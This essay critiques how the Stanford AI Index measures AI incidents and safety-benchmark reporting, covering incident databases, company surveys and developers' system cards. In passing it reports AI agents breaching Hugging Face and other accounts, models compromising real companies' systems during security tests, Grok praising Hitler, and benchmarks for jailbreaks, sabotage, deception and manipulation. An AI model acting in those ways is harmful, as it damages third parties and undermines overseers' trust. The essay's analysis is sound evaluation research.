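Every entry in the AIID adds one to the total, however serious the event. A corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or a death may qualify as an incident. The Index's examples from 2024 include a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had spent a long time talking to a chatbot. Readers cannot tell from the annual total alone whether incidents are becoming more serious.

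The total also combines different problems. Two of the three cases that Stanford HAI describes from 2025 are frauds. In one, criminals used AI-generated videos to impersonate a Chinese actor, and in the other, criminals copied the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer. In the third case, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update relaxed its filters. The tools in the fraud cases may have worked as their makers intended. More such fraud is harmful, but it is poor evidence about whether developers can control what their models do, which was the problem at Hugging Face.

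The fake shop also shows how hard it can be to establish cause. Criminals built fake websites long before generative AI, and experts cited by Stanford HAI say that AI makes such scams much easier. Before counting the case, an editor following the AIID's rules would have to decide whether the same customers would have lost money without AI.

The number of incidents also depends on where one event ends and the next begins. For example, the count for the Hugging Face breach varies greatly depending on what one counts.

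| What one counts | Number for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Events in the attacker's log | More than 17,000 |
| Reports attached to the AIID entry | 12 |
| Records in the OECD monitor | At least 2 |
| Incidents in the AIID | 1 |

The first figure comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune reports that most of the actions failed, so the figure would be a bad measure of harm. The AIID, by contrast, counts everything as one incident, even though two of the articles attached to its entry report that the agents also compromised a customer of another technology company, Modal Labs, and several other outside accounts and services.

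The AI Incident Database has at least two separate entries for a similar set of events, in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. One entry concerns a software package that ran on 15 real systems. The other concerns a research model that scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Both editorial decisions are defensible, because OpenAI's agents carried out one connected attack, while the Anthropic entries describe different actions. But comparing the two companies by number of entries would make Anthropic look worse for that month's disclosures, without showing which breaches did more damage.

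McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), who worked on the AIID, described a growing queue of reports that didn't meet its definition of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed a separate category of "issues" for risks that hadn't yet caused a harmful event. It also introduced "variants", further incidents involving the same system, similar causes and similar harms. The AIID groups variants under the first known case. This keeps one faulty product from filling the database with similar entries, but a fault that affects a thousand people can look much like one that affects a single person.

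The AIID's treatment of these cases suits its main purpose, which is to help people learn from past failures. An engineer needs one clear account of each kind of failure, and a thousand near-identical entries would get in the way. But the Index uses the database to measure total harm, which requires counting every case.

### Criticisms and the maintainers' replies

Critics of incident databases usually say that they miss most incidents. Reuel wrote that the true number was probably higher than the AIID's because many incidents never reach the media. Stanford HAI adds that less accessible regions may be underrepresented.

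Atherton and McGregor, who maintain the database, agree. They expect it to overrepresent cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and to miss harm to marginalized groups and harm inside private organizations. They ask editors to search local and non-English sources where they can, and they tell researchers not to treat a lack of entries as evidence that a country or industry has had no incidents.

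Another criticism is that incidents have no agreed definition. Reuel noted that experts spent 2024 discussing how to define and track incidents, especially serious ones, without reaching a consensus. The AI Incident Database's editors answer that AI itself has no settled definition, so they use "adaptive criteria", a set of rules that grows as new cases come up. This lets them respond to new kinds of harm, but part of any long-term trend may come from changes in the rules.

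The latest version of the guide, from October 2026, contains one such rule. A campaign, such as a coordinated fraud, may have its own entry, and so may individual events within it, provided each entry is useful on its own. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to create entries "merely to multiply records", but the rule still allows one operation to count several times. If editors now use the rule more often than before, this will slightly raise the totals for 2026 and later.

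The database can also repeat claims that later turn out to be false, because its editors summarise what sources allege or establish and don't investigate events themselves. The maintainers use cautious wording and revise or remove an entry if later reporting undermines it. A careful reader of the entry can see words such as "allegedly", but the Index's annual totals count the entry without them.

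The maintainers are stricter than the Index about how the totals should be used. Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of the gaps in coverage. The Index never calls its totals rates, but it provides no measure of exposure with them, and readers who want to know whether AI is becoming safer will tend to read them as rates.

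### What companies report about themselves

Surveys avoid some of these problems. They can capture incidents that never reached the press, and researchers know how many companies answered, so they can calculate what share reported an incident. The Index and McKinsey surveyed companies together in two successive years, and 8% of organizations reported an AI incident each year.

Among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Stanford HAI describes the results as an increase in the number of incidents, but McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which draws on the same survey, calls the frequency of incidents "stable".

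Converting the percentages to numbers of firms helps explain the disagreement. In the first survey, 8% of the 759 respondents is about 61. In the second, which McKinsey conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, 8% of the roughly 500 respondents is about 40.

| Incidents in the year | First survey | Approximate firms | Second survey | Approximate firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 26 | 29% | 12 |
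| 3–5 | 30% | 18 | 50% | 20 |
| 6–9 | 13% | 8 | 13% | 5 |
| 10 or more | 11% | 7 | 8% | 3 |
| Unknown | 5% | 3 | 0% | 0 |

The jump from 30% to 50% is therefore a change from about 18 firms to about 20. The percentage rose so much mainly because far fewer firms reported one or two incidents. Even if both surveys were random samples, which they weren't, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 19 points.

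The average number of incidents per affected firm barely changed, from about 4.1 in the first survey to 4.2 in the second, taking the middle of each range and counting "10 or more" as 10. Across all the firms that answered, the average was about a third of an incident per firm in both years. These are rough estimates from a small number of firms, but they support McKinsey's description better than Stanford HAI's. The AIID's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025.

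The survey also suggests how much the press misses. In the first survey, about 61 firms had an average of 4.1 incidents each, or roughly 250 in total. The AIID recorded 233 worldwide in 2024. The two sources don't count exactly the same things, and many of the firms' incidents may have been minor. But if the 759 firms surveyed had more incidents than the database recorded worldwide, the share that reaches the database must be very small. A modest change in press attention could then change the AIID's total a great deal, even if the actual number of incidents stayed the same.

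### Reconciling 8% with 56%

The 2025 edition also included a survey by Accenture, another consultancy, and researchers at Stanford. They questioned 1,500 large organizations in January and February 2025, and the results look far worse than McKinsey's:

- 56% of respondents reported an adversarial attack, meaning an attempt to make an AI system fail or misbehave
- 55% reported a privacy violation
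- 51% reported unintended decisions by an AI system
- 47% reported biased models
- 46% reported a performance failure

If these are percentages of all 1,500 organizations, at least 56% had an incident, which is seven times McKinsey's figure. The Accenture survey covered two years and McKinsey's covered one, but this explains little of the gap. If 8% of firms had an incident each year, independently of the year before, only about 15% would have one within two years.

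More likely, the percentages have different denominators. The chart's label, "% of respondents", could mean all respondents or only those who had already reported an incident. The five percentages add up to 255, so respondents picked between two and three of the five types on average. An average that high is easier to explain if the chart counts only companies that had incidents than if it covers large companies in general.

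The survey's first round filtered some questions in this way. In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) asked companies about safeguards only for the risks those companies had called relevant. A similar filter on the incident question would remove most of the conflict with McKinsey's results. However, in commentary for the Index, Reuel treats the percentages as ample evidence that many organizations struggle to control AI, which makes more sense if the percentages cover all the companies surveyed.

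The samples and questions differ too. The Accenture survey covered only organizations with at least $500 million in annual revenue, while McKinsey's included smaller ones. In the first round, Reuel and colleagues also selected companies that had identified AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years, and such companies may be more likely to notice incidents. McKinsey's survey used the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm, but a respondent to the Accenture survey might have ticked "adversarial attack" for an attack that did no damage.

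Neither survey can show what share of companies has AI incidents. McKinsey's 8% may be too low, since it depends on one person knowing about an incident and being willing to admit it. The Accenture percentages can't replace it until the researchers state who the respondents in that chart were.

### Policies on paper

The 2026 edition reports that the share of businesses without a responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. With several hundred respondents in each year, sampling error can't explain a change of this size. If the two samples contained different companies, the way McKinsey chose respondents might explain part of it. The second survey went to people with responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment, and a company that employs such a person is more likely to have a policy than one that doesn't.

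The figure comes from a question about the effects of these policies, where "have not implemented" was one of the possible answers, so a change in how many organizations had a policy affects other comparisons in the same chart. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organizations whose policies had improved their operations rose from 32% to 36%, but more organizations had a policy in the second year. Among those that did, the share was 42% in the first survey, according to Reuel's figures, and works out at about 40% in the second. There was no sign that the policies had become more useful to the average company that had one.

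In the second survey, 25% of organizations credited their policies with reducing the number of incidents, although only 8% had reported any incidents in either year. Some respondents may have been thinking of earlier incidents or ones they believed they had prevented. Either way, the 25% figure reflects opinions about the policies more than it measures their effect.

Self-reports of good practice tend to be flattering. Reuel and colleagues list several reasons to be careful with their survey, including respondents' wish to give socially acceptable answers and the likelihood that companies interested in the subject were more willing to take part. They kept the answers anonymous and screened out careless ones, but acknowledge that their sample may not represent companies in general.

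They also scored each company from 0 to 100 on organization, such as governance and support from senior leaders, and separately on whether it had put specific safeguards into full operation. On organization, 9% of companies reached the top level, but only 0.8% did on safeguards. The average safeguards score was about 35, and 7% of companies scored zero, meaning that they had none of the relevant safeguards fully in place. A company can therefore adopt a policy, leaving the group without one and improving the Index's figure, before it changes how its AI systems run.

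## The table of safety benchmarks that developers report

The reporting table is a grid of models against benchmarks, with a tick wherever the developer published a result. It covers tests published when a model is released, whereas incident counts and company surveys cover AI already in use. Stanford HAI prints one grid for capability and another for responsible AI, and compares them to argue that developers agree on how to test a model's capabilities but not on how to test its safety.

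In the 2026 edition, the capability grid has ticks in 36 of its 63 cells and the responsible-AI grid has ticks in 5 of 63. The year before, the responsible-AI grid had 17 ticks. The gap between the two grids is well supported, but the fall from 17 to 5 depends heavily on which models and benchmarks the staff chose.

### What earns a tick

Stanford HAI described the method in the appendix to the 2024 edition. The staff chose one flagship model from each of five developers and read the official paper released with it. They ticked every academic benchmark for which that paper reported a result. They ignored results that the developer or anyone else published later. They also left out academic and professional exams, tests of anything other than text, and the developer's internal metrics.

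Suppose a developer releases a model in March with a paper that reports the model's scores on BBQ, the stereotype test, and on a private set of 5,000 harmful requests. In May the developer adds a result on HarmBench, a public test of refusals. Under the 2024 rule, the developer gets one tick, for BBQ. The private test can't earn a tick however demanding it is, and the HarmBench result doesn't count because the developer added it after the release.

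The appendix to the 2025 edition has no such description, and the text around the 2026 tables doesn't restate the rule. The staff have dropped at least part of it, since both later capability tables include MMMU, which has questions about images, and AIME, a mathematics exam for American school students. Neither would have qualified in 2024. It is unclear whether the staff also relaxed the rule about later documents, which could matter a lot for developers that publish their safety results some time after launch.

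A tick shows that a developer reported a result, whatever the score, so a model that does terribly on HarmBench gets the same tick as one that does well. Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess* (2024) gave Meta "top marks" for testing Llama 2 on three of the five benchmarks listed that year. Those marks were for publishing results and didn't reflect how safely Llama 2 behaved.

Two developers with ticks in the same row may have reported different tests. One capability row covers MMLU (a large set of general-knowledge questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version) and MMMLU (a translation into other languages). A developer gets the tick for reporting any of the three, although scores on different tests aren't directly comparable. The responsible-AI grid has no rows that combine benchmarks like this, so its ticks are harder to get.

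### The nine rows

The 2025 and 2026 editions use the same nine responsible-AI benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Whether a model's answers follow social stereotypes | Researchers at New York University |
| HarmBench | Whether a model still refuses harmful requests when testers attack it with automated methods | The Center for AI Safety and university researchers |
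| Cybench | Whether a model can solve hacking exercises from security competitions | Researchers at Stanford |
| SimpleQA | Whether a model answers short factual questions correctly | OpenAI |
| Toxic WildChat | How a model responds to toxic messages from real conversations with ChatGPT | The Allen Institute for AI and university researchers, who collected the conversations |
| StrongREJECT | How much useful help a model gives with forbidden requests after a jailbreak | Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley |
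| WMDP | Whether a model knows things that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks | The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academic partners |
| MakeMePay | Whether a model can talk another model into handing over money | OpenAI |
| MakeMeSay | Whether a model can get another model to say a secret word | OpenAI |

BBQ, HarmBench, Toxic WildChat and StrongREJECT test how a model behaves. Cybench, WMDP, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay mainly test what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, so a high score suggests greater risk. SimpleQA mostly tests knowledge.

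Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) lists Cybench among the tests of AI agents, where a higher score counts as progress, while the responsible-AI chapter of the same edition treats publishing a Cybench score as safety reporting. Both uses are reasonable, because managing the risk of AI hacking requires knowing how well models hack. But a developer could get credit for safety reporting by advertising its model's hacking skill, without having tested any safeguards.

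OpenAI, one of the developers in the table, made three of the nine tests. In 2025 its two models, o1 and GPT-4.5, each had results on six tests, twice as many as any other model. The list therefore matched the results OpenAI was publishing in early 2025 much better than those of any other developer. Stanford HAI called the nine benchmarks "prominent" that year but didn't explain how its staff had picked them.

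### The results in three editions

The first reporting table, in 2024, listed five responsible-AI benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen test for toxic language, and BOLD and BBQ test for bias. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all reported TruthfulQA results. No other benchmark was reported for more than two models, and none of the five were reported for Mistral 7B. The chapter's first highlight was that standardized evaluations of responsibility were "seriously lacking".

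For 2025, the staff replaced every responsible-AI row except BBQ. They can't have based the choice on popularity among researchers, because in Stanford HAI's count of 2023 papers mentioning each benchmark, BBQ came last of the five with 75 and TruthfulQA came first with 369. The 2025 edition explained that TruthfulQA had struggled to gain traction, even though more developers had reported it than any other benchmark in the 2024 table.

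Stanford HAI doesn't print totals for its tables, but the ticks can be counted in the text of the PDF files.

| Edition | Models | Responsible-AI ticks | Capability ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 9 of 25 (36%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| 2025 | 7 | 17 of 63 (27%) | 34 of 42 (81%) |
| 2026 | 7 | 5 of 63 (8%) | 36 of 63 (57%) |

The text of the 2026 edition matches this count. Stanford HAI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two responsible-AI benchmarks, and that only GPT-5.2 has a StrongREJECT result. Claude has three of the five ticks, and GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large have one each.

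The drop from 36% to 27% between the first two editions means very little, because four of the five original rows were gone. The drop from 27% to 8% looks more like a trend, since the rows stayed the same. The 2026 edition doesn't mention the second drop. It describes the gap between capability and responsible-AI reporting as one that "persists", although by its own table the gap had grown much wider in relative terms. The capability grid was three times as full as the responsible-AI grid in 2025 and seven times as full in 2026.

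All three editions warn against assuming that a blank cell means a test wasn't run. In 2024, Stanford HAI noted that all five developers mentioned running other, non-standard tests. The 2025 edition adds that many developers do evaluate safety, but often internally. According to the 2026 edition, the leading companies conduct internal evaluations, red teaming and alignment testing, but rarely disclose the results through a common set of benchmarks. The Index's finding therefore shows what outsiders can compare, but not how much testing takes place.

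### How many models can be compared

The number of pairs of models with a tick in the same row measures comparability more directly than the share of ticks, which includes results that can't be compared with anything because no other developer reports the benchmark. If *n* models have a tick in a row, that row allows *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Seven models make 21 pairs, so nine rows allow at most 189 comparisons.

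In the 2026 responsible-AI grid, GPT-5.2 has one tick, in a row where no other model has one. Claude has three ticks, each in a different row, and Mistral has one, which may or may not share a row with one of Claude's. The grid therefore allows at most one comparison between models, and possibly none. The smaller 2024 grid allowed five or six out of a possible 50.

The capability grid in 2026 has 36 ticks in nine rows, an average of four per row. They allow at least 54 comparisons, however they are distributed. Some of these comparisons may be unsound, because two of the rows pool different versions of a test. Without those two rows, there are at least 30.

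From the developers' own figures, someone choosing between these seven models could compare many of them on mathematics or coding, but at most two on any of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks. This is the best evidence in the tables for the Index's main claim.

### Where the missing ticks went

The fall from 17 ticks to 5 looks like a retreat across the whole industry, but most of it comes from one company.

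| Developer | Models in the 2025 table | Ticks | Model in the 2026 table | Ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 and GPT-4.5 | 12 | GPT-5.2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 | Gemini 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 0 | Grok 4.1 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | 0 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0 |
| Mistral | None | – | Mistral 3 Large | 1 |

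OpenAI lost 11 ticks, and the other developers together lost one. Part of OpenAI's loss comes from the staff's choice of models. The 2025 table included two OpenAI models with six ticks each, but in the 2026 table Mistral, with one tick, replaced the second OpenAI model. This substitution alone lowered the total by five ticks, without any change in developers' behaviour.

A fairer comparison uses one model from each of the six developers that appear in both editions. Either OpenAI model can represent the company in 2025, since both have six ticks. The total still falls steeply, from 11 of 54 (20%) to 4 of 54 (7%), but five of the seven lost ticks are OpenAI's. The other five developers went from five ticks to three, a change too small to say much about.

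Meta and xAI have no ticks in the 2026 table, but they had none in 2025 either, so the table can't show that they became less open about safety. OpenAI changed the most. It had reported more of the listed benchmarks than any other developer, and now reports only one of them.

### Less testing, less publication or different tests

Cells in the table may be blank because developers ran fewer safety tests, ran the tests but published fewer results, or published results from tests that aren't on the Index's list.

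A blank column can be misleading. Grok 4.1 has no ticks in either of the 2026 grids, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model helped with requests that break xAI's safety policy. The model's two versions did so 7% and 5% of the time in ordinary use, and no more than 2% of the time when testers added a jailbreak. These figures come from an internal dataset, so they wouldn't count under the 2024 rule. The card also reports results on AgentHarm, a public benchmark for whether a model will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. The two versions complied with 14% and 4% of those tasks. This result has no tick because AgentHarm isn't one of the nine rows.

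One of Grok 4.1's blank cells may be an error. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* reports that the model had a 0% success rate as the attacker in MakeMeSay, which is on the Index's list. This means that Grok never manipulated the other model into saying the target word, perhaps because it couldn't or wouldn't, though VentureBeat took the score as a sign that Grok resists manipulation. If xAI published that result at the launch, the table should have six ticks instead of five, which is still very few.

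A later card from the same developer, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, still has a section on WMDP, one of the older tests on the list. It also adds sections on the Virology Capabilities Test, CyberGym and HackerBench, which the Index wouldn't count because they aren't on the list.

The format of OpenAI's documents may partly explain its blank cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) supplements the GPT-5 system card and refers readers to it for the safety measures, which had largely stayed the same. If OpenAI documented GPT-5.2 in a similar way, some relevant results might be in the earlier card. A staff member who read only the GPT-5.2 document would then leave cells blank for tests whose results OpenAI had published a few months before, for a closely related model. The new model would still be harder to compare, but the blank cells wouldn't mean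 that OpenAI had given up the tests.

The tables contain no good evidence for the first explanation, that developers test less. There is some evidence for the other two. xAI publishes safety results that the Index doesn't count. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index also fell in 2025, which fits a general decline in publication, although that index covers much more than safety tests.

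The Index staff could distinguish between the second and third explanations by counting every safety test in each release document, including those not on their list. If the total fell, developers would be publishing less. If the total held steady while the listed tests disappeared, developers would have switched to other tests. The count would not show how much testing developers do in private.

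### How much the choice of rows matters

The staff kept the responsible-AI rows the same from 2025 to 2026 but updated the capability rows. They dropped MATH-500, replaced the 2024 AIME exam with the 2025 one, and added four newer benchmarks: ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath, τ²-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. They had changed the capability rows even more the year before, when they kept only MMLU from the nine rows in the 2024 table.

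The capability and responsible AI grids are hard to compare because the capability grid uses newer benchmarks. Developers stop reporting a capability benchmark once their models score too high for it to distinguish between them, and both the developers and the Index then move to newer ones. For responsible AI, the Index staff checked models from late 2025 against a list of benchmarks from early 2025. The 2026 edition gives dates for seven of those benchmarks, none later than 2024. A capability grid that still used HellaSwag, BoolQ and the other rows from 2024 might also look rather empty.

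The capability grids show a sign of this ageing. Five capability rows appear in both 2025 and 2026, if the two AIME exams count as one row. In 2025 those rows had at least 27 ticks out of 35, and in 2026 they had at most 26. (These limits come from the totals for each model. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has only three ticks in the whole 2026 grid, so it can't have more than three in these rows.) Reporting on a fixed set of capability benchmarks therefore also fell, though probably by much less than reporting on the responsible-AI benchmarks.

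The choice of rows could affect the result. At least four of the nine responsible-AI rows in 2026 are empty. If the staff replaced two of them with newer public tests, such as AgentHarm and the Virology Capabilities Test, and *k* of the seven developers had reported each new test, the table would have 5 + 2*k* ticks instead of five.

| Developers reporting each new test | Total ticks | Share of 63 cells | New comparisons between models |
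|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8% | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 11% | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 17% | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 21% | 12 |
| 6 | 17 | 27% | 30 |
| 7 | 19 | 30% | 42 |

These numbers are hypothetical, and only a check of all seven release documents would show which line is closest to the truth. But they show the limits of what a different choice of tests could have changed. If four developers had reported each new test, the average for a capability row, the number of ticks would have more than doubled. The responsible-AI grid would still have been much emptier than the capability grid. Even with two full rows, it would have had 19 ticks against 36.

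The Index's claim about a gap is better supported than any claim that reporting fell by 70% in a year. If six of the seven developers had reported both new tests, the total would have matched the 2025 figure of 17. That seems unlikely, but even somewhat wider reporting of the tests would have made the decline moderate.

The staff could make the comparison fairer by choosing both sets of rows the same way. For instance, they could list the nine capability benchmarks and the nine safety benchmarks that appear most often in that year's release documents. If developers have no common safety tests, even the most popular ones would have few ticks, and an outdated list could not be the reason. They could print the old rows next to the new ones to keep a consistent series.

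### The claim that benchmarking is increasing

The first highlight of the 2026 chapter is that responsible-AI benchmarking "is increasing" but not keeping up with AI. The text under this heading, which Stanford HAI also presents online, contains no figure for an increase. It only contrasts the two kinds of reporting and mentions the rise in incidents. The chapter's only measure of how often developers report responsible-AI benchmarks fell.

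The headline makes more sense if "benchmarking" means building tests. The chapter's overview mentions an expansion in safety benchmarks, and the chapter covers several that weren't in the 2025 edition. KaBLE has 13,000 questions that test whether a model can tell knowledge from belief. INTIMA has 368 prompts for studying how chatbots behave as companions. The chapter also lists 26 benchmarks for particular languages and regions, though most test how well a model handles a language, which is only loosely related to safety.

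It could also mean that outside organisations run more safety tests. The 2026 chapter would support this, since it includes AILuminate scores as well as HELM Safety. But Stanford HAI notes that the best-known public evaluators, including Artificial Analysis, Epoch and Arena, mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and image handling. It doesn't count the benchmarks that exist or the models that outsiders test each year, so it doesn't measure growth in either sense.

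The headlines have become more optimistic over the three editions. In 2024, standardized evaluations were "seriously lacking". In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, responsible-AI evaluation was "still uncommon", but new benchmarks were beginning to emerge. By 2026, benchmarking was increasing. Meanwhile, the share of ticks in the table fell from 36% to 27% to 8%. Both trends can be true if researchers are building more tests while developers report fewer of the ones listed, but someone who read only the headline would probably assume that developers were reporting more.

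Some coverage repeated only the second half of the sentence. AI News, a trade publication, said that safety benchmarking was not keeping pace and that the numbers showed it, then described the mostly empty table. That is closer to what the table contains, but a mostly empty table can't show the pace of change.

### When a shared benchmark fails

Stanford HAI treats the capability benchmarks as an example that responsible-AI reporting could follow. The 2026 edition names SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can fix problems in real software, as part of the "shared standard" that makes it easy to compare models, verify results and track progress.

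In February 2026, two months before that edition came out, OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified as a useful measure of coding ability. It had helped create the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that could reject a correct solution. The 138 problems were about 28% of the benchmark, so the confirmed flaws affected at least 16% of it. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could partly reflect memory.

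The reporting table would not show any of this, because a tick in the row for SWE-bench Verified would record only that a developer published a score, not how well the benchmark worked. Widespread reporting made the scores look comparable, but models could have seen different numbers of the problems in training. A difference between two scores might then have little to do with coding ability.

If every developer adopted the same safety benchmarks, the table would fill up, but the published scores could improve without the models becoming much safer. HarmBench and StrongREJECT use public lists of harmful requests, and a developer could train its model to refuse those requests without much changing how it responds to new ones. To prevent this, the maintainers of the shared tests would have to keep some items secret and replace the others regularly, which would make results harder to compare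 from year to year.

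## Why developers report so few shared safety benchmarks, and what other audits find

Release documents can help explain the blank cells in the reporting table. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has three ticks, more than any other model in the 2026 table, but the table omits most of the safety tests its developer published.

### What one system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than 150 pages long. Its table of contents lists roughly 50 safety tests, depending on how one counts the subsections. Two tests on the Index's list, BBQ and Cybench, appear in the card's headings. The Index's third tick for the model may be for SimpleQA, since the card has a section on factual questions.

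| Part of the card | What Anthropic tested | Tests on the Index's list |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Responses to harmful and harmless requests, child safety, political bias | BBQ |
| Honesty | Factual questions, questions that rest on a false premise | Possibly SimpleQA |
| Agentic safety | Malicious use of the model as an agent, and attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads | None named |
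| Alignment | Sabotage, deception, excessive agreement with users, behaviour when the model recognises a test | None named |
| Dangerous capabilities | Biology, automated AI research, hacking | Cybench |

The alignment part takes up about 50 pages, and Anthropic could have left it out without losing a tick.

An outsider could compare few of these results with those of other developers. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and it describes the model as "likely the best-aligned frontier model in the AI industry to date". To check that claim, a reader would need results from the same tests on competing models. The card includes comparisons with outside models, made with an auditing tool called Petri, but Anthropic ran those too. Government testers in the UK and the US also examined the model, on a smaller range of risks.

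Developers do share some tests that the Index doesn't list. For example, the Claude Opus 4.5 card and SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 both include CyberGym, a test of hacking skill. A later Anthropic system card lists it again with newer tests such as ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz, and Anthropic's June 2026 card has a similar set. Both later cards still have a section on BBQ, but neither includes Cybench among its cyber capability tests. If the Index staff kept the same nine rows, Anthropic could lose a tick for replacing Cybench with several newer hacking tests.

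The only tick for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is for StrongREJECT, which isn't in the headings of the Claude Opus 4.5 card. OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether their models refuse harmful requests, but if they use different requests, readers can't tell from the two refusal rates which model is safer.

### How many developers publish any risk results

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 13 companies, gives credit for in-house tests as well as public ones, so it avoids the problem of an outdated list. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They resolved disagreements by discussion, then gave the companies a chance to make corrections.

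The table shows how many of the 13 companies disclosed each kind of information.

| What the company disclosed | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the capabilities it trained for, or the risks it considered | 7 | 9 |
| Results of tests it ran before release, published at release | 12 | 4 |
| Code and prompts that let others repeat the tests | 2 | 1 |

The four companies that published risk results at release were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. More companies named the risks they considered than named the capabilities they trained for, but far fewer published their findings on those risks. This is good evidence for the gap the Index claims between capability and safety reporting, because the choice of benchmarks can't have caused it.

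The count is already somewhat out of date. The researchers scored each company on a flagship model from around May 2025, which the company either chose or was assigned. They scored xAI on Grok 3 and gave it no points for risks, but by November 2025 xAI was publishing safety results for Grok 4.1.

The last row of the table also weakens Stanford HAI's argument that shared capability benchmarks make results easy to verify. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material appeared in its training data. Shared benchmarks make scores easier to compare, but readers still have to trust the companies that produced those scores.

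This audit's method and data are separate from the AI Index's, but it isn't fully independent of the Index. Nestor Maslej, who edited the Index's 2025 edition, is one of the audit's eight authors, and several of the others work at Stanford.

### Problems with the tests themselves

Anka Reuel, who wrote the Index's 2025 chapter, later helped lead *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study that asked developers why they report so little. She and her colleagues interviewed 10 people from companies and non-profit developers and kept their names confidential. They concluded that some gaps exist because the subject is hard to measure, and others because developers have decided it isn't a priority.

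For some subjects, developers have no good test to report. One interviewee said that most kinds of social impact lack meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones takes a lot of time. The pattern of reporting partly fits this explanation, since developers report most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech, which another interviewee considered easier to measure than other kinds of social impact.

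But a lack of tests can't explain why developers stopped reporting things they had already measured. Reuel and colleagues rated the detail of each report from 0 to 3. For environmental impact, the average fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 average covers only four models, but scores also declined through the years between.

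Stanford HAI says shared fairness tests are lacking because fairness depends on context. A metric that suits a hiring tool may be useless for a medical diagnosis, so a single score for a general-purpose model could mislead. This is a good reason not to rely too much on BBQ, but it explains little about the rest of the reporting table, because BBQ is the only one of the nine benchmarks that mainly tests for bias. BBQ is also one of the few that Anthropic has kept reporting. Stanford HAI acknowledges that tests of refusals and jailbreaks apply more uniformly, but developers report those inconsistently too.

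Public tests also become less reliable when models see some of their problems in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's card shows how easily this can happen. Anthropic initially wrote that Claude Opus 4.5's training data included only the public training set from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, but later corrected this to say that it also included the public test set. The published scores came from a separate set that Anthropic hadn't trained on, but a score on the public test set would have been misleading.

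Anthropic also tested whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic had planned to rule out a dangerous level of ability if the model scored below certain thresholds, but the model roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. That may have been the best evidence available, but another developer's staff could easily apply a different standard.

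These problems are a good reason for developers to drop old safety tests, but they don't explain why developers agree on new capability tests and not on new safety tests.

Publishing a test on the most dangerous subjects could cause harm. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might contain information useful for making one. This is a strong reason to keep the questions secret but a weaker reason to keep the scores secret, because an outside institute could run a private test on every developer's model and publish only the results.

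Security disclosures offer a partial precedent. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. The researchers think companies can give that much detail with little or no loss of security.

### Incentives not to publish

Commercial incentives better explain why developers publish capability results and withhold safety results. One company interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Wan and colleagues similarly argue that a high capability score helps a company sell its model, while a published risk could help a customer who later sues.

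If this is right, developers should disclose more when their customers ask for it. Businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they have more reason to ask than someone using a chatbot at home. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon's model business does too, but it scored only 39 out of 100. With only four companies to compare, the evidence is suggestive at best.

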